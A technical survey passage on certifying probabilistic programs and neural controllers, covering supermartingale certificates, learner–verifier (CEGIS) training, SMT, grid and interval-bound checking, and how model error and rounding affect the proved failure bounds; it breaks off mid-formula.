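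One of their examples is a protocol that sends packets over an unreliable channel and gives up on a packet after a set number of failed attempts. The bound to prove for the probability of giving up is

1 − (1 − 0.01^tries)^packets.

With three tries per packet and a thousand packets this is about 0.001, but a single proof covers every choice of the two numbers.

Caesar supports Park induction, k-induction and rules for lower bounds, including the optional stopping rule of Hark and colleagues. It warns users who apply a rule in the wrong direction, such as Park induction for a lower bound on wp. When a proof fails, the bound may be false, or the invariant may just be too weak. To show that an upper bound is false, a user can have Caesar unroll the loop a fixed number of times. This underestimates the wp, so the upper bound is false if it is smaller than the underestimate.

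In 2023, *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* reported an average of 0.2 seconds per benchmark program and a maximum of 2.3 seconds. If the program and invariant use only linear expressions, as in the copying example, an algorithm can always decide whether the invariant is valid. Continuous random numbers are harder to handle because the expected values become integrals. Batz and colleagues extended Caesar to uniform distributions by replacing each integral with a sum that approximates it conservatively.

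The user still has to supply the invariant. Schröer and colleagues plan to add automatic searches for invariants, including some that use language models, but they describe no support for neural networks as invariants. In principle, a user could write out a small network of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or 0, whichever is larger. Such a network is piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. It is more practical to check a neural certificate with a specialised tool and state the resulting bound in the proof as an assumption about the controller. The combined proof is valid only if both tools are correct and describe the same controller.

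## Training a neural certificate from samples and counterexamples

Caesar checks an invariant that the user must find. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) automates the search by alternating between two programs. A learner proposes a certificate that satisfies the required conditions at a finite set of sample states. A verifier, usually an SMT solver, then looks for any state where the certificate violates a condition. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the learner tries again. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces the method to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues on writing programs automatically, and remarks that an imprecise learner and an exact verifier work surprisingly well together.

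### Neural ranking supermartingales

*Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2021) extended this approach to probabilistic programs by training networks as ranking supermartingales. In its main example, a collector draws marbles until they have at least a target number of red ones and a target number of blue ones. Each draw is red with probability 0.01 and blue otherwise. Let r and b be the numbers of red and blue marbles still needed, which become negative if there is a surplus.

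The sum r + b falls by 1 with every draw but has no lower limit, because the collector may draw thousands of surplus blue marbles while waiting for a red one. The function max(r, 0) + max(b, 0) is never negative and falls by at least 0.01 per draw in expectation. It is also a neural network with two ReLU units.

To train such a network, Abate and colleagues run the program and repeat the loop body several times from each state it visits. The loss is high wherever the network's value does not fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, after the loop body runs. In the marble example, some weights have to be exactly 0, but gradient descent only brings them close to 0, so they round the weights to various precisions and send around 100 versions to the verifier in each round. The method succeeded in at least 8 of 10 runs on each of 30 programs. Three existing tools could not prove termination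 for 12 of these programs, though they were much faster on the ones they could handle.

### A loss function for safety

A useful safety certificate, unlike a ranking supermartingale, must be high on unsafe states and low on starting states. Abate and colleagues, who introduced the "repulse" program discussed earlier, use a network whose output is the sum of the ReLU units in its last layer. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so V ≥ 0 holds whatever the weights are. The loss has three terms, each an average over sampled states:

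- 10 × the average of max(0, 1 − V(s)) over unsafe states;
- 10⁵ × the average of max(0, X[V](s) − V(s)) over all other states;
- 1 × the average of V(s) over starting states.

The first two terms are zero if the certificate's conditions hold at every sample. The third pushes the bound down. The second has a large weight, so even slight violations add substantially to the loss. For example, if V rises by 0.001 in expectation at one of 1,000 sampled safe states, this adds 10⁵ × 0.001/1,000 = 0.1 to the loss, as much as raising the bound by 0.1 would.

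Gradient descent works better on smooth functions, so Abate and colleagues replace each ReLU in the network, max(0, z), with log(1 + eᶻ) during training. The two functions differ by up to 0.69, which is large relative to the value of around 1 that V should have on unsafe states. They therefore train V to reach some large number α there instead, so that the difference is relatively small. They restore the ReLUs before the check.

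The repulse program shows how counterexamples correct a candidate. At each step x falls by 2 or rises by 1 with equal chance. The program stops at 0 or below and fails at 11. Suppose x starts at 5 and takes only whole-number values, and the network has a single neuron:

V(x) = max(0, (x − k)/(11 − k)).

This function is 0 up to k and rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 11. A larger k gives a lower value at the start. If the samples are 5, 8 and 11, the conditions hold at all of them for k up to 4, and k = 4 gives V(5) = 1/7. But the verifier finds that x = 4 breaks the decrease condition, because V(4) = 0 and the program moves from 4 to 5 half the time. With 4 among the samples, the largest k that works is 3, and then x = 3 is a counterexample. After three more rounds k reaches 0, and V(x) = x/11 meets the conditions at every state. This proves that the probability of failure is at most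 5/11, or 0.455.

The true probability is 0.052, so one neuron gives a poor bound. A second neuron allows a bend in the line. For example,

V(x) = (max(0, x) + max(0, 2x − 11))/22

also meets all the conditions, and it halves the bound to 0.227. Gradient descent would not land on such round numbers, but it tends to fail in the same way, by making V too low between the samples.

### Exact and sampled expectations

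The second loss term contains the post-expectation X[V](s), which Abate and colleagues compute in two ways. In the program-aware version, the tool PSI derives a formula for it from the program's code. In the program-agnostic version, the learner runs one step of the program many times from each sampled state and averages V over the results. Averaging works even when the formula is too awkward for training, but the result contains random error.

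Sampling error cannot make the final bound false, because the verifier does not use the sample averages. It derives the exact post-expectation from the code and checks the conditions at every state, so it rejects any candidate that only appeared to satisfy them. Badly chosen samples or loss weights cannot make the bound false either, but they can slow training, loosen the bound or prevent the method from finding a certificate.

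The guarantee depends on the verifier. *Data-Driven Invariant Learning for Probabilistic Programs* (Bao, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) used Wolfram Alpha to look for counterexamples to learned invariants. On one of its programs, Wolfram Alpha missed the counterexamples to some complicated candidates, so the tool wrongly accepted them.

Sampling also works poorly for rare events. In the marble program, the 2021 method's success rate dropped once the probability of a red marble fell below about 1 in 128, because too few samples contained one. The events that matter in safety problems can be much rarer. Suppose a fault has probability one in a million per step, and the learner samples 1,000 next states from each state. For 99.9% of states, the samples will contain no fault, so the network trains on a system that appears never to fail. The verifier will reject the result, but sampling again from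 the counterexample will probably miss the fault too. The program-aware version avoids this problem because its formula includes the fault with its exact probability.

### Results on 17 programs

Abate and colleagues ran both versions ten times on each of 17 small programs. Some run on hardware with random faults, and others move a robot that must avoid a hazard. The networks had one or two layers with one to four neurons each.

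For comparison, Abate and colleagues searched for linear certificates using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, a linear inequality holds at every state in a region described by linear constraints exactly when some non-negative combination of those constraints implies it. This turns the search into a linear program, which a computer can solve very quickly. But the user has to supply a region in which the linear function is never negative, which they did by hand.

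The table gives the bounds on the probability of failure for six of the programs, averaged over successful runs.

| Program | Linear | Network, sampled expectations | Network, exact expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| persist 2d | none found | 0.1026 | 0.1175 |
| cliff crossing | 0.4546 | 0.0553 | 0.0591 |
| repulse100 | 0.0991 | 0.0288 | 0.0268 |
| faulty concave | 0.1819 | 0.1399 | 0.1356 |
| faulty easy1 | 0.0801 | 0.1007 | 0.0865 |
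| faulty walk | 0.0121 | 0.0173 | 0.0166 |

On four programs, including persist 2d, only the networks produced a bound. On six others, they improved on the linear bound by 0.04 to 0.40. The remaining seven were simple programs for which Abate and colleagues used a single neuron, and the linear bounds were slightly better. The largest relative difference was on faulty walk, where the network's bound was up to 43% higher.

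Each version found a valid certificate in at least eight of ten runs on every program, with one exception. On a variant of repulse100, the program-agnostic version succeeded every time, but the program-aware version always failed because its formula for the post-expectation contained jumps, which gradient descent handles badly. Where both worked, exact expectations gave the lower of the two bounds on 12 of 16 programs, usually by a small margin. One likely reason is that the loss counts apparent rises in V but not falls, so random error pushes training towards certificates with more slack than necessary.

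Finding a linear certificate took less than 0.4 seconds. With sampled expectations, the networks took 14 to 169 seconds to train and 2 to 85 seconds to check. With exact expectations, training took only 3 to 45 seconds.

### Very small risks

Abate and colleagues print the code of a few programs, so readers can compare their bounds with the true probabilities. In the program faulty concave, each pass through the loop has a 0.1% chance of a fault early in the job and a 1% chance later. The exact probability of failure is 0.118, so the network's bound of 0.136 is quite tight. A linear certificate gives a looser bound because it has to allow for the higher fault rate throughout.

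The other bounds are much looser. In cliff crossing, a robot takes about 50 steps along a road. In each step it drifts one unit towards a cliff with probability 0.1, and otherwise moves one unit back unless it is already at the safe edge. It falls if it gets 11 units from that edge. The linear bound is 5/11, rounded up, which comes from allowing for an expected drift of 0.1 in every step. But each time the robot leaves the edge, its probability of reaching the cliff before returning is only 8/(9¹¹ − 1), or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so its probability of falling within 50 steps is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. The network improved the bound from 0.45 to 0.055, which is still more than 40 million times the true probability.

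The program repulse100 takes the same random steps as repulse, but starts at 10 and fails above 100. The network proves a bound of about 0.027. The golden-ratio certificate worked out earlier proves a bound of about 10⁻¹⁹, which is close to the exact probability.

The network's bound is so loose largely because it has only three neurons, each of which can add one bend to V. Under this program's decrease condition, V can rise over the next unit by no more than it rose over the previous two units combined. If the slope before a bend is a, V can rise by 2a over the unit that contains the bend and by 3a over the next one, so a bend can at most triple the slope. One neuron is needed to make V rise at all, so only two are left to steepen it, and a starting slope of a can grow to at most 9a. Since V(10) is at least 11a, V(101) can be at most about 75 times V(10), so no network of this kind can prove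 a bound below 0.013. A single layer would need some 40 to 50 neurons to get close to 10⁻¹⁹.

Adding neurons may not be enough, because reducing a bound that is already small barely lowers the loss. Reducing it from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the loss by less than 0.001. An average violation of just 10⁻⁸ in the decrease condition raises the loss by as much. A designer who can accept a risk of at most one in a million could not use the network bounds for cliff crossing or repulse100, although both programs are far safer than that.

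Kushner's tactic of raising a certificate to a power does much better without any training. For repulse100 with whole-number positions, the linear function (x + 100)/201 still satisfies the decrease condition when raised to the 48th power, which proves that the probability of failure from x = 10 is at most 3 × 10⁻¹³. This suggests training a network to represent the logarithm of a certificate, as some later work does, so that equal changes in its output multiply the bound by equal factors.

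### Learning formulas instead of networks

Counterexamples can also guide a search for ordinary formulas, which people can read and verifiers can often check more easily. Bao and colleagues' tool, Exist, treats this search as a regression problem. It runs a whole loop 500 times from each of 500 random starting states and averages the quantity of interest. It then fits a decision tree with a simple formula at each leaf, rounds the numbers and checks the result. For a loop that adds 1 to n until a coin with probability p of heads stops it, the expected final value of n is its starting value plus 1/p, which the tree can express directly. Exist also makes 30 copies of each counterexample so that the other data do not outweigh it.

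Exist found exact invariants for 14 of 18 programs. On some of the others it came close but got the numbers slightly wrong, in one case producing 2.63n − 0.02 where the correct formula contained 2.625n. Sampling whole runs would also work badly for rare failures. If the probability of failure is one in a million, 250,000 runs will usually contain no failures.

Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, avoid sampling altogether. The user supplies a bound to prove, and the learner chooses the coefficients of a piecewise linear formula with a solver. One example sends 8 million packets over a channel that loses each attempt with probability 0.001, and gives up after ten losses in a row. The program has about 80 million states. The first formula has the form

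α × sent + β × fail + γ,

where "sent" counts delivered packets and "fail" counts consecutive losses. Setting all three coefficients to 0 fails when one packet remains and nine attempts in a row have been lost, since the next attempt then fails with probability 0.001. This counterexample gives the learner an exact linear constraint:

0.001 ≤ 7,999,999α + 9β + γ.

After six such constraints, the tool finds an invariant that proves a failure probability of at most 0.9, while the true probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. No formula of this form can prove a bound of 0.8, because it has to add the same amount for a packet's first loss as for its ninth. Its value must reach 0.001 after nine losses, so each loss must add about 0.00011. Around 8,000 packets will be lost on their first attempt, which brings the total to 0.89.

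Batz and colleagues split the states into regions with separate formulas when a simple formula fails. With eight regions, they prove a bound of 0.05 for every version of the protocol with up to 8 million packets and a limit of five or more losses. Their tool was faster than Exist on 30 of 32 programs, but the comparison required only I ≤ Φ(I), which does not by itself make I a valid lower bound. It also beat Storm, a leading tool for computing such probabilities, on some finite systems, though its speed depended heavily on how tight the requested bound was. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* solves an optimisation problem instead of using counterexamples, so the user does not have to supply a bound in advance.

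### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning may be another source of certificates. It trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, using the rewards the program receives. The policy's value function U(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from state s, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate this function.

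Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that a suitable reward turns the value function into a certificate. The simplest case is a policy that should visit a target again and again. Let the reward be 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, and let

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s).

W is never negative, because U cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). States outside the target give no immediate reward, so U(s) = γ × X[U](s). The expected next value of U is therefore U(s)/γ, which is higher than U(s), so W falls in expectation. If the expected time to reach the target is at most H steps from every state, this expected fall is at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this bound is 0.0037.

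The paper gives two kinds of reward for other ω-regular properties, which a Streett supermartingale can prove. The first requires knowing the states from which the policy will never again visit certain sets, which is usually unrealistic. The second requires only the specification, but it discounts rewards in only some states, and its effect on learning in practice is an open question.

The experiments used a maze of 400 cells in which a robot slips sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, the researchers tested one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. All eight good policies gave valid certificates and all eight bad ones failed the check. But the researchers calculated the value functions exactly, by solving linear equations, and existing tools can already verify a maze of this size directly. Learned value functions would contain errors,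 and it is not yet known how often they would pass the check or how to repair those that failed.

The theorems also cover only properties that hold with probability 1. To bound a probability below 1, the natural choice is to give a single reward of 1 when the system fails. Without discounting, the value function U is exactly the probability of ever failing, which is the best possible certificate. With a discount factor γ < 1, the expected next value of U from a safe state s is U(s)/γ. This is larger than U(s) wherever failure is possible, so U violates the decrease condition.

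## Checking a neural certificate over every state

The supermartingale argument requires a network to satisfy the certificate conditions at every state, not just the sampled ones, and a violation in a small region can invalidate the whole bound. In the Gaussian example, x moves to 0.9x + w, where w has standard deviation 0.1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The function x² falls in expectation wherever |x| is above 0.23, which is 77% of the safe set. If we ignored the remaining 23%, x² would give an upper bound of 0 on the probability of ever failing from x = 0. The true probability is 1, because runs keep returning to the region where x² rises in expectation.

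A verifier therefore has to prove that a certificate V meets its conditions at every state. This is difficult because X[V](s) is an average over the noise, which is an integral if the noise is continuous, and because there are usually infinitely many states.

A small system with a known answer helps to compare ways of checking a certificate over every state. Its state x lies between −1 and 1. The controller applies u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u + w = 0.5x + w, where w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The target is |x| ≤ 0.2, and the candidate certificate is the two-neuron network V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. Outside the target, the noise cannot change the sign of the state, so the expected value of V after one step, X[V](x), is 0.5|x|. V therefore falls by more than 0.1 per step on average, which makes it a ranking supermartingale.

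### Bounding the average over the noise

If the noise takes finitely many values, the post-expectation is a weighted sum, such as ½V(x − 2) + ½V(x + 1) for the program repulse. For continuous noise, a tool such as PSI can sometimes derive an exact formula of the kind Abate and colleagues give their verifier. This formula may be more complicated than the network. In the small system, V is piecewise linear, but inside the target X[V](x) is the parabola 1.25x² + 0.05.

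Batz and colleagues point out two limits of exact integration. Some integrals have no closed form, and others produce numbers such as π, which are hard for automated tools to reason about. In their example, a program draws a point uniformly from the unit square and adds 1 to a counter if the point lies within distance 1 of the corner (0, 0). The expected increase is π/4, the area of a quarter circle of radius 1.

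Replacing the noise by its average value avoids the integral, but is valid only if the function is linear in the noise. The average point of the square, (½, ½), lies inside the quarter circle, so this shortcut gives an increase of 1. It can also underestimate the expected value, which is unsafe. In the Gaussian example it gives 0.81x² as the expected next value of x², which would falsely certify that the system never fails from x = 0, although it is certain to fail.

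Batz and colleagues use Riemann sums instead. They cut each side of the square into N equal slices, which gives N² cells, and replace the function on each cell by its highest value there, so the sum is never below the true integral. With N = 16, the circle overlaps 214 of the 256 cells, and the sum is 214/256, or about 0.836, which proves an upper bound of 0.85. Using the lowest value on each cell gives a lower bound of 183/256, or about 0.715. As N grows, both sums approach the exact value.

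An SMT solver can prove the bound of 0.85 without calculating these highest values, because the highest value of a function on a cell is at most b exactly when its value at every point of the cell is at most b. The solver shows that the average of the 256 values is at most 0.85 for every choice of one point in each cell. The invariant "count so far plus 0.85 for each remaining draw" then proves that a loop that draws M points has an expected count of at most 0.85M.

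The method directly supports only uniform distributions and coin flips. Batz and colleagues show that, for a fairly general class of programs with loops, no algorithm can confirm every true upper bound on an expected outcome, although an algorithm can eventually refute every false one.

For neural certificates, Lechner and colleagues divide the noise into cells in a similar way. For each cell they compute an upper bound on V over all the next states that its noise values can produce, and weight it by the cell's probability or an upper limit on that probability. The sum bounds X[V]. In the small system at x = 0.2, where the exact value is 0.1, the results are:

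| Noise cells | Upper bound on X[V](0.2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.106 |

Using a single cell amounts to assuming the worst noise at every step. This makes the bound equal to V(0.2), so V does not appear to fall. Lechner and colleagues compared their bounds with 1,000-sample averages at 100 random states of a pendulum and found the bounds tight even with a modest number of cells.

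Gaussian noise has no largest value, so dividing its range into finitely many cells would leave some cells infinitely wide. Lechner and colleagues first rewrite such noise as a function of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then divide that interval into finitely many cells. The outermost cells still contain arbitrarily large disturbances, so the bound is finite only if V has an upper limit. Their bounded state space guarantees that limit. For a barrier function on an unbounded space, capping V at 1 provides it.

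### Asking a solver for a violating state

An SMT solver can deal with all states at once. To prove that the probability of failure is at most p, Abate and colleagues ask Z3 whether there is a state s such that

- s is unsafe and V(s) < 1, or
- s is not unsafe and X[V](s) > V(s), or
- s is a starting state and V(s) ≥ p.

If no such state exists, the bound holds. A binary search between 0 and 1 finds a suitable p, and ten halvings narrow the bound to within 0.001.

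The network is easy to translate into a formula. A ReLU unit y = max(0, z) becomes "either z > 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". The solver has to rule out a violation in every combination of these cases across the units.

The two-neuron certificate for repulse from the previous section is V(x) = (max(0, x) + max(0, 2x − 11))/22. Its decrease condition involves V at x, x − 2 and x + 1, so the formula contains six ReLU units. Each unit is either active or inactive, which gives up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Only seven can occur because there is only one variable, and in each the condition is a linear inequality in x. With many variables and neurons, far more combinations can occur.

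Z3 can return x = ½ as a counterexample to this certificate, because V(½) is 0.023 and the expected value of V after one step is 0.034. The certificate is still valid for runs that start at a whole number, which never visit ½. Z3 treats x as an arbitrary real number unless the formula restricts it, so adding the condition that x is whole removes the counterexample. Without it, the learner has to satisfy the certificate's conditions at states that no run can reach, which usually loosens the bound.

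Formulas built from polynomials are decidable in principle, though the search may take too long. Models of physical systems often also contain sines and exponentials, which the solver dReal handles by tolerating a small numerical error δ. If dReal reports that no violating state exists, the certificate is valid. Its other answer means only that a violating state exists once every inequality is relaxed by δ, so the certificate may still be valid.

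Suppose V falls by 0.0005 in expectation everywhere the condition applies, and δ is 0.001. The relaxed search accepts any state where V falls by less than 0.001, which includes all of these states, so dReal can report a spurious counterexample. One can test the reported state separately, repeat the search with a smaller δ, or train the network to have more slack. But if X[V] equals V exactly, as it does when V is the true probability of failure, spurious counterexamples remain possible for every positive δ.

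### Checking grid points with a margin

Another approach checks finitely many states and extends the result to the rest using a limit on how fast the functions can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Lr. Lechner and colleagues place grid points so that every state outside the target is within distance τ of one of them. They require V to fall by more than a certain margin at each grid point.

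To derive the margin, let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the system's update function and the controller. Take any state x and a grid point g within τ of it:

1. V(x) is at least V(g) − L_V τ.
2. The controller's actions at x and g differ by at most L_π τ. With the same noise, the next states therefore differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ.
3. The values of V at those next states differ by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. This holds for every noise value, so it also holds on average, and X[V](x) is at most X[V](g) + L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ.

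Subtracting the third result from the first shows that the expected fall at x is at least the fall at g minus Kτ, where

K = L_V (L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than Kτ at every grid point, the smallest excess over Kτ is a positive number d, because there are finitely many grid points. V therefore falls by at least d at every state outside the target, as a ranking supermartingale must.

In the small system, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5. The exact Lipschitz constant of V is 1, which gives K = 2.5. But verifiers usually bound a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying bounds for its layers. Here the product is 2, because it includes the response of both neurons to a change in x, although only one is active at a time, and this doubles K to 5.

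Even 2.5 is larger than necessary, because the formula doesn't account for the controller's action partly cancelling the change in x. If we treat the controller and the system as one function, its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and K is 1.5. The fall is 0.5|x|, so a constant of 0.5 would be enough. The table shows how many evenly spaced grid points each value requires to cover the states outside the target.

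| How K is calculated | K | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| From the exact formula for the fall | 0.5 | 2 |
| Controller and system as one function | 1.5 | 10 |
| Separate constants, exact L_V | 2.5 | 18 |
| Separate constants, L_V from the layers | 5 | 38 |

The number of points grows roughly in proportion to K in one dimension and to K⁶ in six, so a tenfold overestimate of K there multiplies the number of points by about a million. Lechner and colleagues therefore also penalise large Lipschitz constants during training.

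The check covers only the decrease condition. The state space is bounded, so V has a lower bound, and adding a constant makes it non-negative without changing how fast it falls. Adding a constant does not work for a barrier function, because it would also raise V at the starting states and weaken the bound on the probability of failure.

A grid check cannot verify a barrier function V if it requires the expected value of V to fall by a positive margin at every state, however fine the grid. On a bounded state space, a continuous V has a lowest point, and its expected value cannot fall from there. The check can succeed only if the condition does not apply around that point. Ranking and reach-avoid supermartingales meet this requirement because their expected value does not have to fall inside the target. Žikelić and colleagues use the same kind of grid to check reach-avoid supermartingales.

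### Bounding the network over boxes

A verifier can compute bounds that hold throughout a region instead of checking individual points. Interval bound propagation starts with a box, which gives a range for each input, and calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. The final range contains every value the network takes in the box.

Interval propagation can give ranges that are too wide because it treats neurons as if they could vary independently. Suppose V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and x lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The first term is at most 0.3 and the second is at most 0.1, so interval propagation bounds V by 0.4. But the two neurons never reach their highest values together, and V is at most 0.3.

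Smaller boxes reduce the error. In the small system with four noise cells, suppose a box runs from a to b on the positive side of the target. The upper bound on X[V] is 0.5b + 0.025, and the lower bound on V is a, so the check succeeds if 0.5b + 0.025 < a. If a box fails, the verifier splits it in half and tries again:

1. The box from 0.2 to 1 fails, since 0.525 is above 0.2.
2. Of its halves, the box from 0.6 to 1 passes and the one from 0.2 to 0.6 fails.
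3. Splitting the failed box gives one from 0.4 to 0.6, which passes, and one from 0.2 to 0.4, which fails.
4. Both halves of the last box pass.

Four boxes thus cover the positive side, and by symmetry four more cover the negative side. These boxes are small only near the target, where the decrease in V has little margin, whereas a uniform grid is equally fine everywhere. A coarse check can weaken the guarantee even when it succeeds. This one proves that V falls by at least 0.025 per step, so the expected time to reach the target from x = 1 is at most 1/0.025 = 40 steps. The true fall of 0.1 would give a bound of 10 steps.

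Much of the remaining error comes from comparing the largest X[V] in a box with the smallest V, although these occur at different states. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs. For x between 0.2 and 1, X[V] is at most 0.5x + 0.025 and V is exactly x, so X[V] − V is at most 0.025 − 0.5x, which is never above −0.075. One box now covers the whole positive side, and the proved decrease is three times as large. Linear bounds also give the correct maximum of 0.3 in the earlier example.

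In continuous time, the integral over the noise disappears. If x drifts at rate f(x) and the noise has strength g(x), the expected rate of change of V is

f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x),

where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives. A ReLU network has corners where these derivatives do not exist, so Neustroev and colleagues use smooth units instead. They build a second network that computes the expected rate of change from the derivatives, and propagate intervals through both networks.

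The verifier splits the state space into equal boxes and bounds V on each. To calculate the proved probability of reaching a target safely, it divides the highest upper bound on V among boxes that touch the starting set by the lowest lower bound among boxes that touch the unsafe set, then subtracts the result from one. It then checks that the expected rate of change of V is negative. This check often fails at first because the expression contains squares and second derivatives, which make its bounds much looser than those on V. The verifier splits each failed box in half along every dimension, so a two-dimensional box becomes four, and repeats this up to a chosen depth. If some boxes still fail, training continues.

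On average, one verification took 15 seconds for a noisy pendulum, which needed about 3 verifications, and 21 seconds for another two-dimensional system, which needed about 11.

V has to fall at states where its value lies between two levels. The rule printed in the paper has the verifier check only boxes whose bounds on V lie entirely between those levels, so it can miss such states in boxes that straddle a level. A sound check must include those boxes, or split them until the ones it skips contain no states where V has to fall.

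### What the proof relies on

A verifier either returns a counterexample or reports that no state violates the certificate's conditions. Anyone can check a counterexample by substituting it into the conditions. A report that no violating state exists is harder to check because it covers infinitely many states, so an error in the solver can produce a false guarantee. This happened when Wolfram Alpha missed counterexamples to learned invariants. Running a second solver offers some protection, and some solvers can also write out a proof that a smaller program can check.

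Errors in the inputs are harder to detect. When Abate and colleagues train with exact expectations, both the learner and the verifier depend on PSI's formula for X[V]. If that formula were wrong, the solver could approve a false certificate. In the grid method of Lechner and colleagues, the user supplies the system's Lipschitz constant. If that constant is too small, the margin will be too small as well. A system with sudden jumps, such as a robot whose foot strikes the ground, may have no Lipschitz constant.

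Rounding is a particular concern when there is no time limit. Single-precision arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, cannot distinguish 0.5 from 0.50000001. Suppose V starts at 0.5 and its expected value rises by 10⁻⁸ per step, an increase that rounding can hide. The c-martingale bound then reaches 1 after 50 million steps, or 58 days at ten steps a second. Interval methods can avoid missing the increase by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Otherwise, the certificate needs more slack than the total rounding error.

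An SMT solver can avoid rounding in the certificate by treating the weights as exact fractions. This is enough for the certificate, which never has to run on the actual machine. The controller does run there, in floating-point arithmetic, so its actions may differ slightly from those of the exact network in the formula. The proof applies to the real controller only if the formula models the controller's rounding or allows for it.

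The formula must also match whether the system runs in discrete or continuous time. Neustroev and colleagues stress that a discrete-time certificate gives no formal guarantee for a continuous-time system. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and halves at each step falls to 0.5 after one unit of time, while one that decays continuously at rate ½ falls only to 0.61. A continuous system can also enter and leave the unsafe set between two steps of the discrete model.

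The theorem that turns the checked conditions into a bound on failure is much less of a concern. Its proof is short, and proof assistants, which check every step of a mathematical argument, already contain most of what it needs. Ying and Degenne (2022) added martingale theory to mathlib, the library of the proof assistant Lean, as they describe in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*. Mathlib now includes the optional stopping theorem for stopping times with a fixed upper limit, and Doob's maximal inequality for the first n steps of a non-negative submartingale, a process whose expected next value is never below its present one.

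Certificates need a result for supermartingales with no last step. The earlier proof of Ville's inequality gets this result by applying optional stopping up to step m and then letting m grow. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, treats all steps at once, using the supermartingale convergence theorem to assign a final value to runs that never reach the level. In Isabelle, another proof assistant, *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) contains many of the same supermartingale results as Lean, and *Doob Convergence* adds the convergence theorem.

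A formal proof also has to define probabilities for events over infinite runs, given only the probabilities for single steps. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes about 10,000 lines of Lean on these one-step probabilities. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines them into a probability for whole runs, and *Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2026) presents its proof in Lean. Continuous-time certificates need further theory, which the project *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* addresses. A fully machine-checked guarantee would also need a formal proof that the verifier's answer establishes the theorem's conditions for the particular network and system.

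## Certificates whose model or check is only approximately right

Even a machine-checked certificate proves a bound only for a model, and the real system's probabilities usually differ from the model's. A small difference has little effect over a few hundred steps, but without a time limit it can make the bound false for the real system.

### How a model error enters the bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that from every safe state, the real distribution of the next state is within distance η of the modelled one, and that V lies between 0 and 1. The worst such error moves a share η of the probability from states where V is 0 to states where V is 1, which raises the average of V by η. So if V never rises in expectation in the model, then in the real system

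X[V](s) ≤ V(s) + η.

V is now only a c-martingale, with c = η, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most V(s₀) + ηT. With V(s₀) = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁶, this bound reaches 1 after 990,000 steps, or 27.5 hours at ten steps a second.

A better proof technique cannot remove the time limit if η is all we know about the error. The model might omit a probability η of failure at each step, which would make eventual failure certain.

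Slack can absorb some model error. If the expected value of V falls by at least d per step in the model, and the error changes that expected value by at most η, then it still falls by at least d − η per step in the real system. But V cannot fall by a fixed amount at every safe state, because it would then be a ranking supermartingale for leaving the safe set, and failure would be certain. Fixed slack therefore suits tasks that end, where V no longer has to fall once the run reaches its target.

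A certificate can tolerate model error over an unlimited run if the error shrinks in proportion to V. Suppose the expected value of V shrinks by at least a fraction κ per step in the model, so that X[V] ≤ (1 − κ)V, and the model error changes the expected next value by at most κV(s). Then the expected value of V does not rise in the real system either. The model can meet this condition without a time limit because V can keep shrinking by a fraction forever without becoming negative.

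In the earlier system, the next state is 0.9x + wx, where w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the expected next value of x² is 0.82x². If the controller is much weaker than modelled, and the factor 0.9 is really 0.99, the expected next value becomes 0.9901x², and x² is still a certificate. But even a tiny amount of unmodelled noise at the resting point, x = 0, removes the guarantee. If the real system also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 that does not depend on x, the expected next value is 0.82x² + 0.000001, which exceeds x² close to 0. The system is then certain to fail eventually, though this may take an extremely long time.

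The alternative is a region that the system cannot leave, such as the safe set in the earlier example where the noise stays between −0.1 and 0.1. As long as that limit on the noise is right, the system stays in the region even if the model's probabilities are completely wrong. A bound on total variation distance cannot establish such a limit, because it always allows a rare, very large disturbance.

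*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, for the systems it studies, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region of this kind. The equivalence fails for some unbounded safe sets. For example, the gambler with favourable bets can avoid ruin forever, but the safe set contains no such region because a long enough losing streak would ruin any fortune.

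### The repulse program with an unfair coin

In the program repulse, from Abate and colleagues, x falls by 2 or rises by 1 with equal probability, and the program fails at 11. Suppose the real probability of a rise is ½ + b. In one step, the expected value of V(x) = r^(x−11) changes by the factor

(½ − b)r⁻² + (½ + b)r.

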